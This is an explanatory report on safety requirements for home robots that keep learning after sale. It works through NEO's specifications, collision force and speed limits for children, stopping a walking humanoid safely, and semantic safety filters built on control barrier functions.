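# Safety requirements for learning robots that live with families and children

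## How home robots work and keep learning after they are sold

A home robot is a machine that works in a private household, sensing its surroundings and responding to them. The term covers vacuum cleaners that cost a few hundred dollars and humanoids that cost as much as a car. Families have lived with the simpler kinds for more than twenty years. Makers now build large AI models into home robots, so one machine can hold a conversation or attempt a chore that no engineer programmed step by step. Many of these robots now also keep changing after they are sold. A safety test before sale examines the robot only as it is at the time, so a year later it may behave in ways that no tester saw.

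### The machines

Robot vacuums are the most familiar home robots. The Roomba, which iRobot first sold in 2002, drives itself around the floor and does little besides clean. Newer versions also keep a map of the rooms.

An AI toy is a children's toy that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. One example is Gabbo, a plush toy from the American start-up Curio. Gabbo can't walk or grip anything, so most worries about it concern what it tells a child and what it records.

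A companion robot is a home robot whose main purpose is conversation or company. LOVOT, from the Japanese firm Groove X, is a small wheeled robot with a soft, warm body that follows people and raises its arms for a hug. Engineers designed most of this behaviour in advance. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) describes it as a designed repertoire and contrasts animal-like robots of this type with newer systems that learn their skills from data.

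A home humanoid has legs, hands and enough weight to hurt someone. A current example is NEO, from 1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California. According to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), it costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, weighs 30 kg, and can lift 68 kg and carry 25 kg. It is about 1.67 metres tall and walks at about 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary human pace, according to *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that it has a soft polymer covering and runs for four hours on one charge.

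NEO can't yet do every chore alone. For a task it hasn't learned, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who sees through the robot's sensors and controls it remotely. This is called teleoperation. It reduces the household's privacy, and *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) lists safeguards the company has promised, including zones of the home that the robot never enters and software that blurs faces.

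1X opened preorders for its home robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025. According to the company's *NEO Factory* (2026), preorders filled the first year's planned production of 10,000 robots within five days. A preorder takes a $200 deposit, so this measures interest more than sales. In April 2026 the company was still giving priority to its own staff, who test the robots at home, and promised that some customers would get theirs before the end of the year. In late August, 凤凰网 reported that no consumer had received one. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, and no reliable report of a customer delivery had appeared by early December. Information about NEO in homes therefore comes from 1X's employees, demonstrations and company announcements, and not yet from families who bought one.

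### From camera to motor

Every robot that moves around a home runs some version of the same loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software picks the next movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. The software's policy is the function that turns what the robot senses and is told into its next actions. Engineers wrote the policy of an early robot vacuum as rules, such as backing up and turning when the bumper is pressed, while most of a humanoid's policy is learned.

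NEO has two wide-angle cameras that each take 90 images a second, microphones that detect the direction of a sound, and motion sensors that register tilt and acceleration. These send data to a computer inside the robot, which controls motors that pull on cords, called tendons by 1X, to move the joints. 1X says that safety-critical functions run on this onboard computer. A robot that had to wait for a distant server before stopping might not stop in time if the family's Wi-Fi were slow or failed. Menik and Jayalath suggest researching a similar split, with balance and immediate reactions handled on the robot, and planning, long-term memory and heavy learning handled on other machines.

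The leading design for a learned policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA: a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, break it into three parts. Say that someone asks the robot to put a cup in the cupboard. A visual encoder turns the camera images into lists of numbers that stand for what is in the scene. A language model combines those numbers with the words of the request and, in many systems, with the current positions of the joints. An action decoder then turns the result into motor commands. Written as a formula, the policy is a probability distribution

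$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far, $l$ is the instruction, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Training happens in stages. The vision and language parts first learn from images and text on the internet. Developers then train the whole model on demonstrations, many of which come from people steering robots by teleoperation. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all demonstrations of

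$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

No term in this sum represents harm. If a robot learned only this way, whether it steered around a toddler would depend on how often its demonstrators did so in similar scenes and on its general knowledge from the internet.

Many VLAs also output a chunk of future actions from a single observation, which makes movement smoother, but the robot checks its surroundings less often. If a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second carried out a one-second chunk without checking, it would cover 1.4 metres on one look at the room. This is only an illustration, as 1X has not said that NEO works this way. NEO's newest model takes a somewhat different approach. 凤凰网 describes it as a "world model", released in January 2026, that responds to a text instruction by generating a video of what should happen next, then works backwards from the video to the movements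 that would produce it.

### How behaviour changes after the sale

Post-deployment learning means any change in a robot's behaviour after sale that comes from new data. New data can change the policy's inputs, $\theta$ in one robot, $\theta$ in all robots, or a separate model elsewhere that the robot depends on. These four routes differ a good deal in who could notice the change.

Stored memory is the simplest way for a home robot to keep learning. The robot saves facts about the household, such as a birthday or where the cups go. When someone speaks to it, software looks up the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the request sent to the model. The model's weights don't change, but the added entries may lead it to produce a different action. An owner can inspect the entries if the maker provides a readable list, but a babysitter has no way of knowing that somebody told the robot last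 week that the four-year-old may have the scissors. Products on sale already use stored memory. Robot vacuums save a floor map, which is a simple version, and Jang and colleagues announced a memory for NEO that recalls earlier conversations and adapts its responses over time.

A robot that adapts its weights on board trains on what it saw and did, and on how its owner praised or corrected it. This changes $\theta$ in that robot alone, so it then differs from every other unit of the same model, including the one in the test laboratory. The owner sees only the robot's behaviour, and the maker sees nothing unless the robot sends back its new weights. Even then, the maker can't tell from the changed numbers what the robot will now do differently.

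Learning after sale is still a research topic for robots that run on large learned policies. Menik and Jayalath say researchers should study how robots can learn from people during long deployments, with no separate training phase. Sony's robot dog AIBO is a partial precedent. Its behaviour changed over time through built-in learning and "developmental" mechanisms, but within a framework that engineers had fixed.

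Fleet learning pools data from many homes. Robots send the company recordings of their camera footage and joint movements, along with any remote operator's commands. The company retrains a shared model on this data and sends the new version to every robot. A family's robot can therefore start behaving differently because of what happened in other homes. The owner sees at most an update notice, even though the company knows what went into the new version. Retraining can also damage skills the robot already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

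1X has said openly that it plans to keep training its NEO robot in customers' homes. Jang and colleagues say that an Expert session helps NEO learn while it gets the job done, and that the robot "grows in abilities with every software update". Abdullahi writes in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that early buyers will help train the product. But no deliveries have been confirmed, so fleet learning from paying households has so far only been announced. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, robots from the new factory were going first to 1X's own laboratory and internal home-testing programme.

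Companies have good reason to want the data. Figure, another Californian maker of humanoids, tested its robots on jobs like folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. This suggests that the right data can greatly improve performance, though the robots still failed to finish the task in 44% of trials. The result supports fleet learning only indirectly, because that dataset is not the same as recordings from customers' robots.

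The last route is an update to a language model hosted elsewhere. A cheap toy can't run a large model, so it sends the child's speech over the internet to a server and plays back the reply. If the company that runs the server replaces the model, the toy talks differently, although nothing inside it has changed. The new model's training data may have no connection with the family. The model's developer knows about the switch and the toymaker may know, but the parents have no update to accept or refuse. The case for taking this route seriously is based on how such products work rather than on measurements in homes.

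It is unclear how far this applies to NEO. Jang and colleagues call its language model "built-in", Abdullahi describes a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own, and *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says 1X developed the model itself.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

Most robots at work today are industrial machines that repeat one job. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at around 5 million. Factories make robots safe largely by controlling their surroundings. A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, the workers who go inside are trained, a supervisor can stop the line, and the parts arrive in the same place every time.

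A home has none of this. In an example from 华尔街见闻, a robot putting a cup in a cupboard has to deal with cups, doors and spaces that differ between households, a child who may suddenly run up, and a pet that may be lying in the way. A two-year-old can't read a warning label and may well try to climb the robot. Visitors, usually called bystanders, have had no instructions and never agreed to the robot's presence. An adult may not be watching either, since one of NEO's selling points is that owners can schedule chores, go out and come back to a tidier house.

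Oitzman reports that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, thinks the shortage of training data for humanoids is easier to solve in homes than in warehouses or factories. Børnich may be right, but the home could still be the more dangerous place to learn. The variety of situations in a home makes the data valuable, and it also means that the robot will keep meeting some that nobody has tested.

Even small error rates add up. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If robots got only one movement in a million wrong, 10,000 of them working at the same pace, the number in 1X's first production run, would still make 100 mistakes a day in total. Most would be minor, such as dropping a towel. Whether a mistake injures someone depends on who is nearby, so an average success rate is a poor measure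 of safety.

### What a safety requirement is

A safety requirement here means a testable condition that specifies who is at risk. The launch announcement's description of NEO as "uniquely safe and compliant around people" doesn't qualify, because no test could disprove it and "people" could mean an engineer or a baby.

One possible safety requirement is that a walking robot must stop before it touches a child between one and four years old who steps out from behind furniture into its path. A child this young doesn't understand what the robot is about to do. A tester can check the requirement by moving a child-sized dummy into the robot's path on a rail and seeing whether the robot stops in time.

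A requirement must also state how many trials to run. If a robot passes $n$ independent trials with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate, under those test conditions, is below roughly $3/n$. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. These results apply only to the robot as it was when tested, so if the maker later sends out a retrained policy, somebody has to decide which trials to repeat.

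## How much force a robot may use near a child

If a robot fails to stop in time, the harm it does depends largely on its weight, its speed and the hardness of its surface. It can hit a child with a moving arm or its body, trap a child's fingers in a joint, pin a child against a wall, fall on someone or drop what it is carrying. Slowing the robot down does little to reduce the danger from dropped loads, because a pan that falls one metre lands at 4.4 m/s however slowly the robot was moving. Hot motors can burn skin and a damaged lithium-ion battery can catch fire, so both need separate safety tests.

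### Impact and clamping

The most detailed limits on contact are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that work beside people. It distinguishes transient from quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, as when a robot arm bumps someone's shoulder. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something so that it can't move away.

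The force of a brief impact depends mostly on how fast and heavy the robot is. When the robot clamps part of the body, its motors keep pushing, so the force depends on how hard they push and how soon the robot lets go. Even with its motors off, a 30 kg robot lying on a child presses down with up to 294 newtons (N), more than twice the 140 N clamping limit for an adult's chest.

People tolerate a brief force better than a lasting one, so for most of the body the limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for clamping. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that. In *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) accept clamping only of the arms and hands. They also want trapped people to be able to free themselves, for example with a switch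 that releases the brakes. A two-year-old won't find the switch, so a home robot has to detect that it has trapped someone and let go by itself.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A simple collision model converts each force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli derive the model step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They also report that ISO kept the force limits unchanged in ISO 10218-2, its 2025 standard for industrial robots.

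Picture the robot as a block of mass $m_R$ sliding at speed $v$ towards a second block, $m_H$, which stands for the part of the body it will hit. A spring of stiffness $k$ between them stands for the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, which happens when both blocks are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum fixes that speed at $v m_R/(m_R+m_H)$. By then the blocks have lost kinetic energy equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu$ is the reduced mass:

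$$\mu = \frac{1}{1/m_H + 1/m_R}$$

This energy has gone into the spring, which stores $F^2/2k$ when the force is $F$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at the largest force allowed on that part of the body, $F_{\max}$, gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

This is the relative speed, so if a child runs at the robot, the child's speed counts too.

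The two masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO sets $m_H$ at 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. For a standing person's thigh, $m_H$ is 75 kg, the mass of the whole body. For the robot, ISO's rule of thumb is $m_R = M/2 + m_L$, where $M$ is the total mass of the moving parts and $m_L$ is the mass of the load.

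For an adult's chest, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. DGUV publishes the same force and stiffness. Suppose that a robot as heavy as 1X's NEO, 30 kg, walks into someone's chest. Its whole body is moving, so a cautious tester would use the full 30 kg for $m_R$. The limit for a brief impact is 280 N, and $k$ is 25,000 N/m:

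$$\mu = \frac{1}{1/40 + 1/30} \approx 17.1 \text{ kg}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{17.1 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.43 \text{ m/s}$$

This limit is less than a third of NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s, at which the same formula gives a force of about 920 N. The model assumes a hard robot. NEO's soft covering would reduce the force, but only a measurement could show by how much. Using 15 kg for $m_R$, the value ISO's rule gives for an unloaded robot, raises the limit only to 0.54 m/s.

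Someone with their back to a wall can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating $m_H$ as infinite in this case. This makes $\mu$ equal to $m_R$ and lowers the limit for the 30 kg robot to 0.32 m/s. The robot must also reduce its force to 140 N within half a second.

The permitted speed varies a good deal over an adult's body, as the same calculation shows for a 30 kg robot:

| Part of an adult's body | Clamping limit | Brief-impact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed |
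|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.53 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.23 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | none | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.17 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | none | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.12 m/s |

DGUV gives no higher limit for a brief blow to the head than for clamping, and asks designers to prevent any contact with the head. The speeds for the skull and face are based on the clamping limits, so they are only illustrations.

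### Why the adult limits don't fit a child

A three-year-old is about a metre tall, so the child's face is near the height of an adult's waist. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s could brush an adult's stomach within the limit, but could hit a child's face at four times the speed calculated for an adult's face. In March 2026, a dancing humanoid's arm struck a child in the face at a shopping mall in Shaanxi, China, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). A factory designer can keep the arm below head height, but that may not be possible in a home with a toddler.

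Using a child's weight in the formula raises the permitted speed for the chest. For a 15 kg child, with the whole body counted as $m_H$, $\mu$ drops to 10 kg and the limit rises from 0.43 to 0.56 m/s, because a lighter body gives way more easily and the spring compresses less. But the collision also makes the child move faster than an adult. If the robot is walking at 1.4 m/s, the child is moving at 0.93 m/s when the force peaks, compared with 0.6 m/s for the 40 kg used for an adult. This may knock the child over, and the model doesn't account for the child hitting the floor.

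The bigger difficulty is that $F_{\max}$ and $k$ come from adults. DGUV's pressure limits, which apply alongside the force limits, are based on tests in which 100 adults reported when pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of those reports, which implies that about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

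More recent experiments haven't supplied figures for children. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* derives limits for people of employable age from tests on 112 volunteers. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports on 37 volunteers in a study of robots working beside employees. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 40 men at 29 places on the body. The average force at which pain began ranged from 24 N to 107 N across those places, and at both extremes the standard deviation was more than half the average. Adults therefore differ widely, and researchers can hardly justify hurting toddlers to find out how children compare.

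ISO doesn't present its figures as suitable for homes. ISO 10218-2 excludes household products from its scope and doesn't cover hazards that arise when the public or "non-working adults" have access (ISO, 2025). Halving $F_{\max}$ for children would halve the permitted speed. That might be a sensible precaution, but no measurement shows that half of $F_{\max}$ is low enough.

### Crash tests with a child dummy

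Crash dummies partly solve this problem. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility device called Qolo into dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. The child dummy was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy was 1.8 m tall and weighed 81.5 kg. Qolo weighed 60 kg alone, similar to some delivery robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. It had a flat nylon plate at the front and travelled on a rail at about 1.0, 1.5 or 3.1 m/s. Collisions near the top speed could happen in a home, because a robot walking at 1.4 m/s and a child running towards it at 1.5 m/s would meet at 2.9 m/s.

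For the head they used the head injury criterion, a standard measure from car safety:

$$\text{HIC}_{15} = \max_{t_2 - t_1 \le 15\text{ ms}} \left[(t_2 - t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

Here $a(t)$ is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end, in seconds, of the interval of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest score. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent jolt count for more than a longer, gentler one. A "serious" injury is level 3 or above on the injury scale that car testers use.

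| What the robot hit | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head (133 kg robot) | HIC 10 | HIC 44 | HIC 549, 14% risk of serious injury |
| Child's chest (60 kg robot) | no significant risk | no significant risk | 32% risk of serious injury |
| Child's chest (133 kg robot) | no significant risk | no significant risk | 51% risk of serious injury |
| Adult's lower leg (133 kg robot) | 8% risk of fracture | 15% risk of fracture | 33% risk of fracture |

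At the top speed the child also faced a 20% risk of serious neck injury. Car testers treat 5% as acceptable for serious injuries.

The child dummy's results at 1.5 m/s and below are reassuring about the collision itself, but not about the fall that may follow. In 7 of the 14 child tests, the dummy's head hit the concrete floor hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The same was true in one of three adult falls. A slower collision didn't reliably make the fall less dangerous. Unlike the dummy, a real child might stay upright or land on a carpet.

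These percentages are rough. Most combinations of speed and body part were tested only once, on a dummy of one child size. Data on injured children are scarce, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled the probabilities from adult data. The dummy also couldn't show damage to organs inside the chest, which can happen without a broken rib. The difference in risk between 1.5 and 3.1 m/s is much better supported than the exact risk at either speed.

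They also fitted a computer model to the head impacts. The model predicts that the risk of a skull fracture for children aged 3 to 12 reaches 5% at 1.41 m/s, almost exactly NEO's walking speed. It also predicts concussion in the smallest children at 0.15 m/s, which is hard to believe because that speed is far below anything they tested. The dummy's score was very low even at 1.0 m/s, and the model's HIC estimate at that speed was off by 32%.

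Nobody appears to have published comparable tests of a home humanoid, which can also swing its arms or fall over. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleges in a lawsuit that its Figure 02 humanoid produced impacts twenty times above the pain threshold. Futurism reports that he also put the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. Figure denies wrongdoing, according to Notebookcheck.

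### Making a robot gentler

Reducing a robot's weight helps most in the arms. For a blow to the face, cutting $m_R$ from 30 to 15 kg raises the permitted speed by only 6%, because the head is so much lighter than the robot. Cutting it from 30 to 3 kg raises the speed by almost half. Paez-Granados and Billard found a similar pattern in their model: the robot's mass made little difference above 20 kg, but the risk was considerably lower when the mass was below 10 kg. Tendons like NEO's can make the arms lighter, since a motor doesn't have to sit at the joint it moves. However, lighter arms are weaker, and anything the robot carries adds to $m_R$.

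An arm's posture matters as well. Engineers can calculate its effective mass for a blow in direction $u$ from

$$\frac{1}{m_R} = u^\top J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^\top u$$

where $q$ is the set of joint angles, $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the hand, and the matrix $M(q)$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed. A straight arm thrusting along its own length puts much more mass behind a blow than one swinging from a bent elbow. ISO's rule of thumb leaves posture out. Zanella and colleagues warn that although it is often too cautious, in some postures it gives too low a mass and therefore permits an unsafe speed.

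Compliant joints give way when something pushes back. Makers can build them with real springs or imitate springs in software. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi used software, and in simulation their controller made robot arms behave as if they were lighter, so the arms could move faster within ISO's limits. But software has to react before the force peaks, which in the contact model happens after $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\mu/k}$ seconds. For a 30 kg robot, that is about 41 milliseconds on a chest and 11 on a face. NEO's cameras take one picture every 11 milliseconds, so a controller that relies on them can't soften a blow to the face once it has begun. Sensors in the joints may be fast enough, and a real spring needs no signal. But springy joints make an arm less precise, which matters for tasks such as putting away glasses.

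A soft covering also works without any sensing. In Paez-Granados and Billard's model, replacing hard plastic with rubber cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%, although they had physically tested only nylon. Padding spreads the force over more skin, so where pressure is the tighter limit, twice the contact area allows twice the speed. Padding doesn't help if the robot hits someone with an object it is holding, such as a saucepan. DGUV adds that even a soft impact can overload deeper tissue or knock a person over. Padding also wears out, gets dirty and traps heat from the motors.

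Paez-Granados and Billard judged limiting a robot's speed near vulnerable people to be the most effective measure. But a robot limited to 0.43 m/s takes 14 seconds to walk down a six-metre hallway, instead of 4 seconds at NEO's usual pace. A maker could have the robot slow down only when it detects a child, but then the child's safety depends on the detector.

### When switching off makes the robot fall

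The standard emergency stop for an industrial arm cuts the power and the arm comes to rest, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". By a rough calculation, if a rigid pole as tall as NEO (1.67 m) tips over from rest, its top is moving at 4.3 m/s when it reaches the height of the child dummy. That is faster than any of the crash tests. A limp robot would probably buckle at the knees and fall at a different speed.

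A two-legged robot has to keep its power on so that it can balance while it stops. Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured stopping times on a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, depending on when the command arrived, because a robot with one foot in the air has to finish the step first. Detection and signalling brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. At NEO's walking speed, a robot could cover up to 1.5 metres in that time. Stopping too abruptly can also make the robot fall.

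The Siemens team also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. Twelve successes exclude only failure rates above roughly 25%, by the $3/n$ rule. Siemens calculates about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours for the power switches in a conventional emergency stop. No such figure exists for the G1's balancing software, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that the complete robot could pass certification.

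Other researchers are training software to judge whether a stop will work. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether the robot would stay upright if someone pressed the emergency button now. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a way to choose what to do when the robot can no longer stop upright, since a controlled fall can then be safer. In simulation, a G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions, which leaves about 6,500 failures. Those positions came from motion-capture recordings unlike the training data, so the failure rate for a robot walking through a living room could be quite different.

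A controlled fall makes sense in a cleared factory cell, but at home the robot could land on a crawling baby. According to Ding and colleagues, research on legged robots has focused on keeping them upright or limiting the damage from a fall. Avoiding people while falling is harder because the robot also has to know where everyone is.

LG avoided much of this by putting its CLOiD home robot on wheels. LG says the base's low centre of gravity makes the robot less likely to tip if a child or pet touches it. However, a wheeled base like this can't climb stairs.

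A maker that keeps the robot's legs should repeat the stopping tests whenever it retrains the balancing software. DGUV similarly advises factories to measure contact forces again after changing a robot's program.

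## Recognising household hazards and stopping safely

A robot can stay within every force limit and still scald someone. If it gently hands a three-year-old a full mug of hot coffee, a collision check would not detect the danger.

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on what an object contains, who receives it or what happened earlier. A robot can carry an empty cup over a laptop but shouldn't carry a full one. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which someone asks a robot arm to move a pan onto a wooden board and then hand it to them. The second request is harmless unless the pan has just been heating up, and a robot that has forgotten this will burn the person who asked. In another test, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. Researchers call these semantic hazards because recognising them requires knowing what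 things are as well as where they are.

### Staying safe when the task goes wrong

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements even in situations nobody planned for, including when it can't finish the job. They call this open-world safety. They report no experiments and argue from thought experiments and other people's results. They also assume that the rest of the robot's software can't bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely.

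This definition has two parts. Protection validity means the robot's current limits match what safety requires now, given its surroundings and what has already happened. Protection viability means the robot still has a way to obey those limits. If the robot has forgotten that a pan is hot, its protection is no longer valid. If it remembers, but has carried the pan into a narrow hallway with a toddler in front and a dog behind, its protection may no longer be viable.

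Tsai and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: the robot misreads the context, loses track of history, or runs out of safe ways to stop. One of their examples can involve all three. Someone asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on the handle of a glass jug near the edge of a table. The robot has handled lamps and jugs before, so it plans a path on which its arm touches only the lamp. As the lamp moves, the cord tightens and drags the jug off the table.

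To prevent this, the robot first has to notice that the cord may run through the handle. If it can't see whether it does, it should look from another angle or ask. It then has to predict that pulling the lamp will move the jug, and limit the lamp's movement. A robot that misses the cord needs better perception, while one that sees the cord and pulls anyway needs better prediction or control.

Suppose the robot notices the cord and puts off moving the lamp, but someone calls it away to another job. When it comes back, it may have lost its record of the cord, or it may rely on an approval from before the interruption. It should look again, since somebody could have moved the jug in the meantime. While moving the lamp, it also needs enough time and slack to put the lamp down, because an abrupt stop could leave the cord pulling on the jug. If the robot gives up on the task but the jug stays safely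 on the table, Tsai and colleagues call the outcome safe non-completion.

A tester could turn this into an experiment by making the same request twice, with the lamp and jug in the same positions, and changing only whether the cord has snagged. If the robot moves the lamp the same way both times and the jug falls, it has missed the hazard.

Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction based on an object's history should last until there is evidence that it no longer applies. If someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, an entry in its task list saying "cleaned" isn't enough reason to use the cloth on a white chair. The robot should inspect the cloth, wash it again or pick another one.

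They also want robots to treat a request differently from a change to a safety rule. If a guest asks for something from a room that the owner has closed to the robot, the request shouldn't reopen the room. Similarly, a child's request for scissors shouldn't override a rule against giving scissors to children. Most current vision-language-action models (VLAs) have no protected place for such rules, and adding a rule to the model's text input doesn't give it priority over later requests.

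### Stopping with a full cup

A robot that refuses a task can still be unsafe if it is already moving or holding something. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki in which a robot arm carrying water made an emergency stop. With a method that ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the method took the liquid into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. These figures come from one movement of an arm fixed in place, so they are weak evidence of how long a walking robot would need to stop.

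The gentler stop took 0.14 seconds longer, so the robot has to start it sooner, which it can do only if it has detected that the cup is full. If a child steps out when there is too little time for a gentle stop, the robot should prioritise avoiding the child over limiting the spill. A humanoid must also keep its balance while it stops.

An abandoned job can remain dangerous after the robot has stopped. If a new request arrives while the robot is holding a hot drink, cancelling the first job in software leaves the drink in its grip, so the robot should put the drink somewhere safe before it starts the new task.

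### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks unsafe ones. One widely used kind relies on a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, where $x$ is the robot's state, such as its position. The function is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. For a robot that must keep off a wet floor, $h$ can simply be the distance to the wet patch. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

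$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. In words, the closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. With $\alpha = 0.25$ per second, a robot 4 metres from the edge may approach at up to 1 m/s, and at 40 centimetres it may approach at only 0.1 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit follows $h(t) = h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets ever closer to zero but never becomes negative. So if the robot starts in the safe region, it stays there.

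The filter also tries to interfere as little as possible. If the robot controls its velocity $u$ directly, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the velocity the policy proposed, and $\nabla h$ points directly away from the nearest edge. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the wet patch and the policy proposes moving towards it at 0.8 m/s and sideways at 0.6 m/s. The filter cuts the speed towards the patch to 0.25 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

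This calculation does not depend on how the policy works, so a maker can retrain the policy and keep the same filter. That is a large part of the filter's appeal for robots that go on learning. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) applies this approach to walking robots, but its filter checks only the clearance around the robot, so it could keep a robot from bumping into a child and still let it deliver the hot coffee.

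### Where the rules come from

The mathematics can only keep a robot out of regions that have been defined, and no engineer can list every region to avoid in every home in advance. Recent systems use a language or vision model to supply the rules.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that identifies safe and unsafe areas from camera images. A vision-language model generates short rules from the images, such as "around the wet floor sign" for an unsafe area or "on the floor" for a safe one. A second model finds the sign and the floor in the image. CORE then uses depth measurements to place these areas on a floor map with 20-centimetre squares, and records how often it has classified each square as safe or unsafe. It treats a square as safe if at least half of those classifications were safe, and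 $h$ is the distance to the edge of the safe area.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to what a robot arm is holding. The system prompts a language model, GPT-4o, with the held object and each object nearby. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output should be that the cup must stay upright and not go above the laptop, and that the arm must move with extra care near the laptop. The software then builds an invisible barrier over the laptop and reduces how fast the arm may approach it. An arm holding a dry sponge can pass over the laptop freely.

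### Results on real robots

Brunke and colleagues had people teleoperate a robot arm along 40 paths with each type of filter. With a filter that only prevented collisions, the arm broke no rules while carrying a dry sponge near some books, but it was breaking a rule 65% of the time when it carried a cup of water in the same scene. With the semantic filter, it broke no rules on any of the 40 paths.

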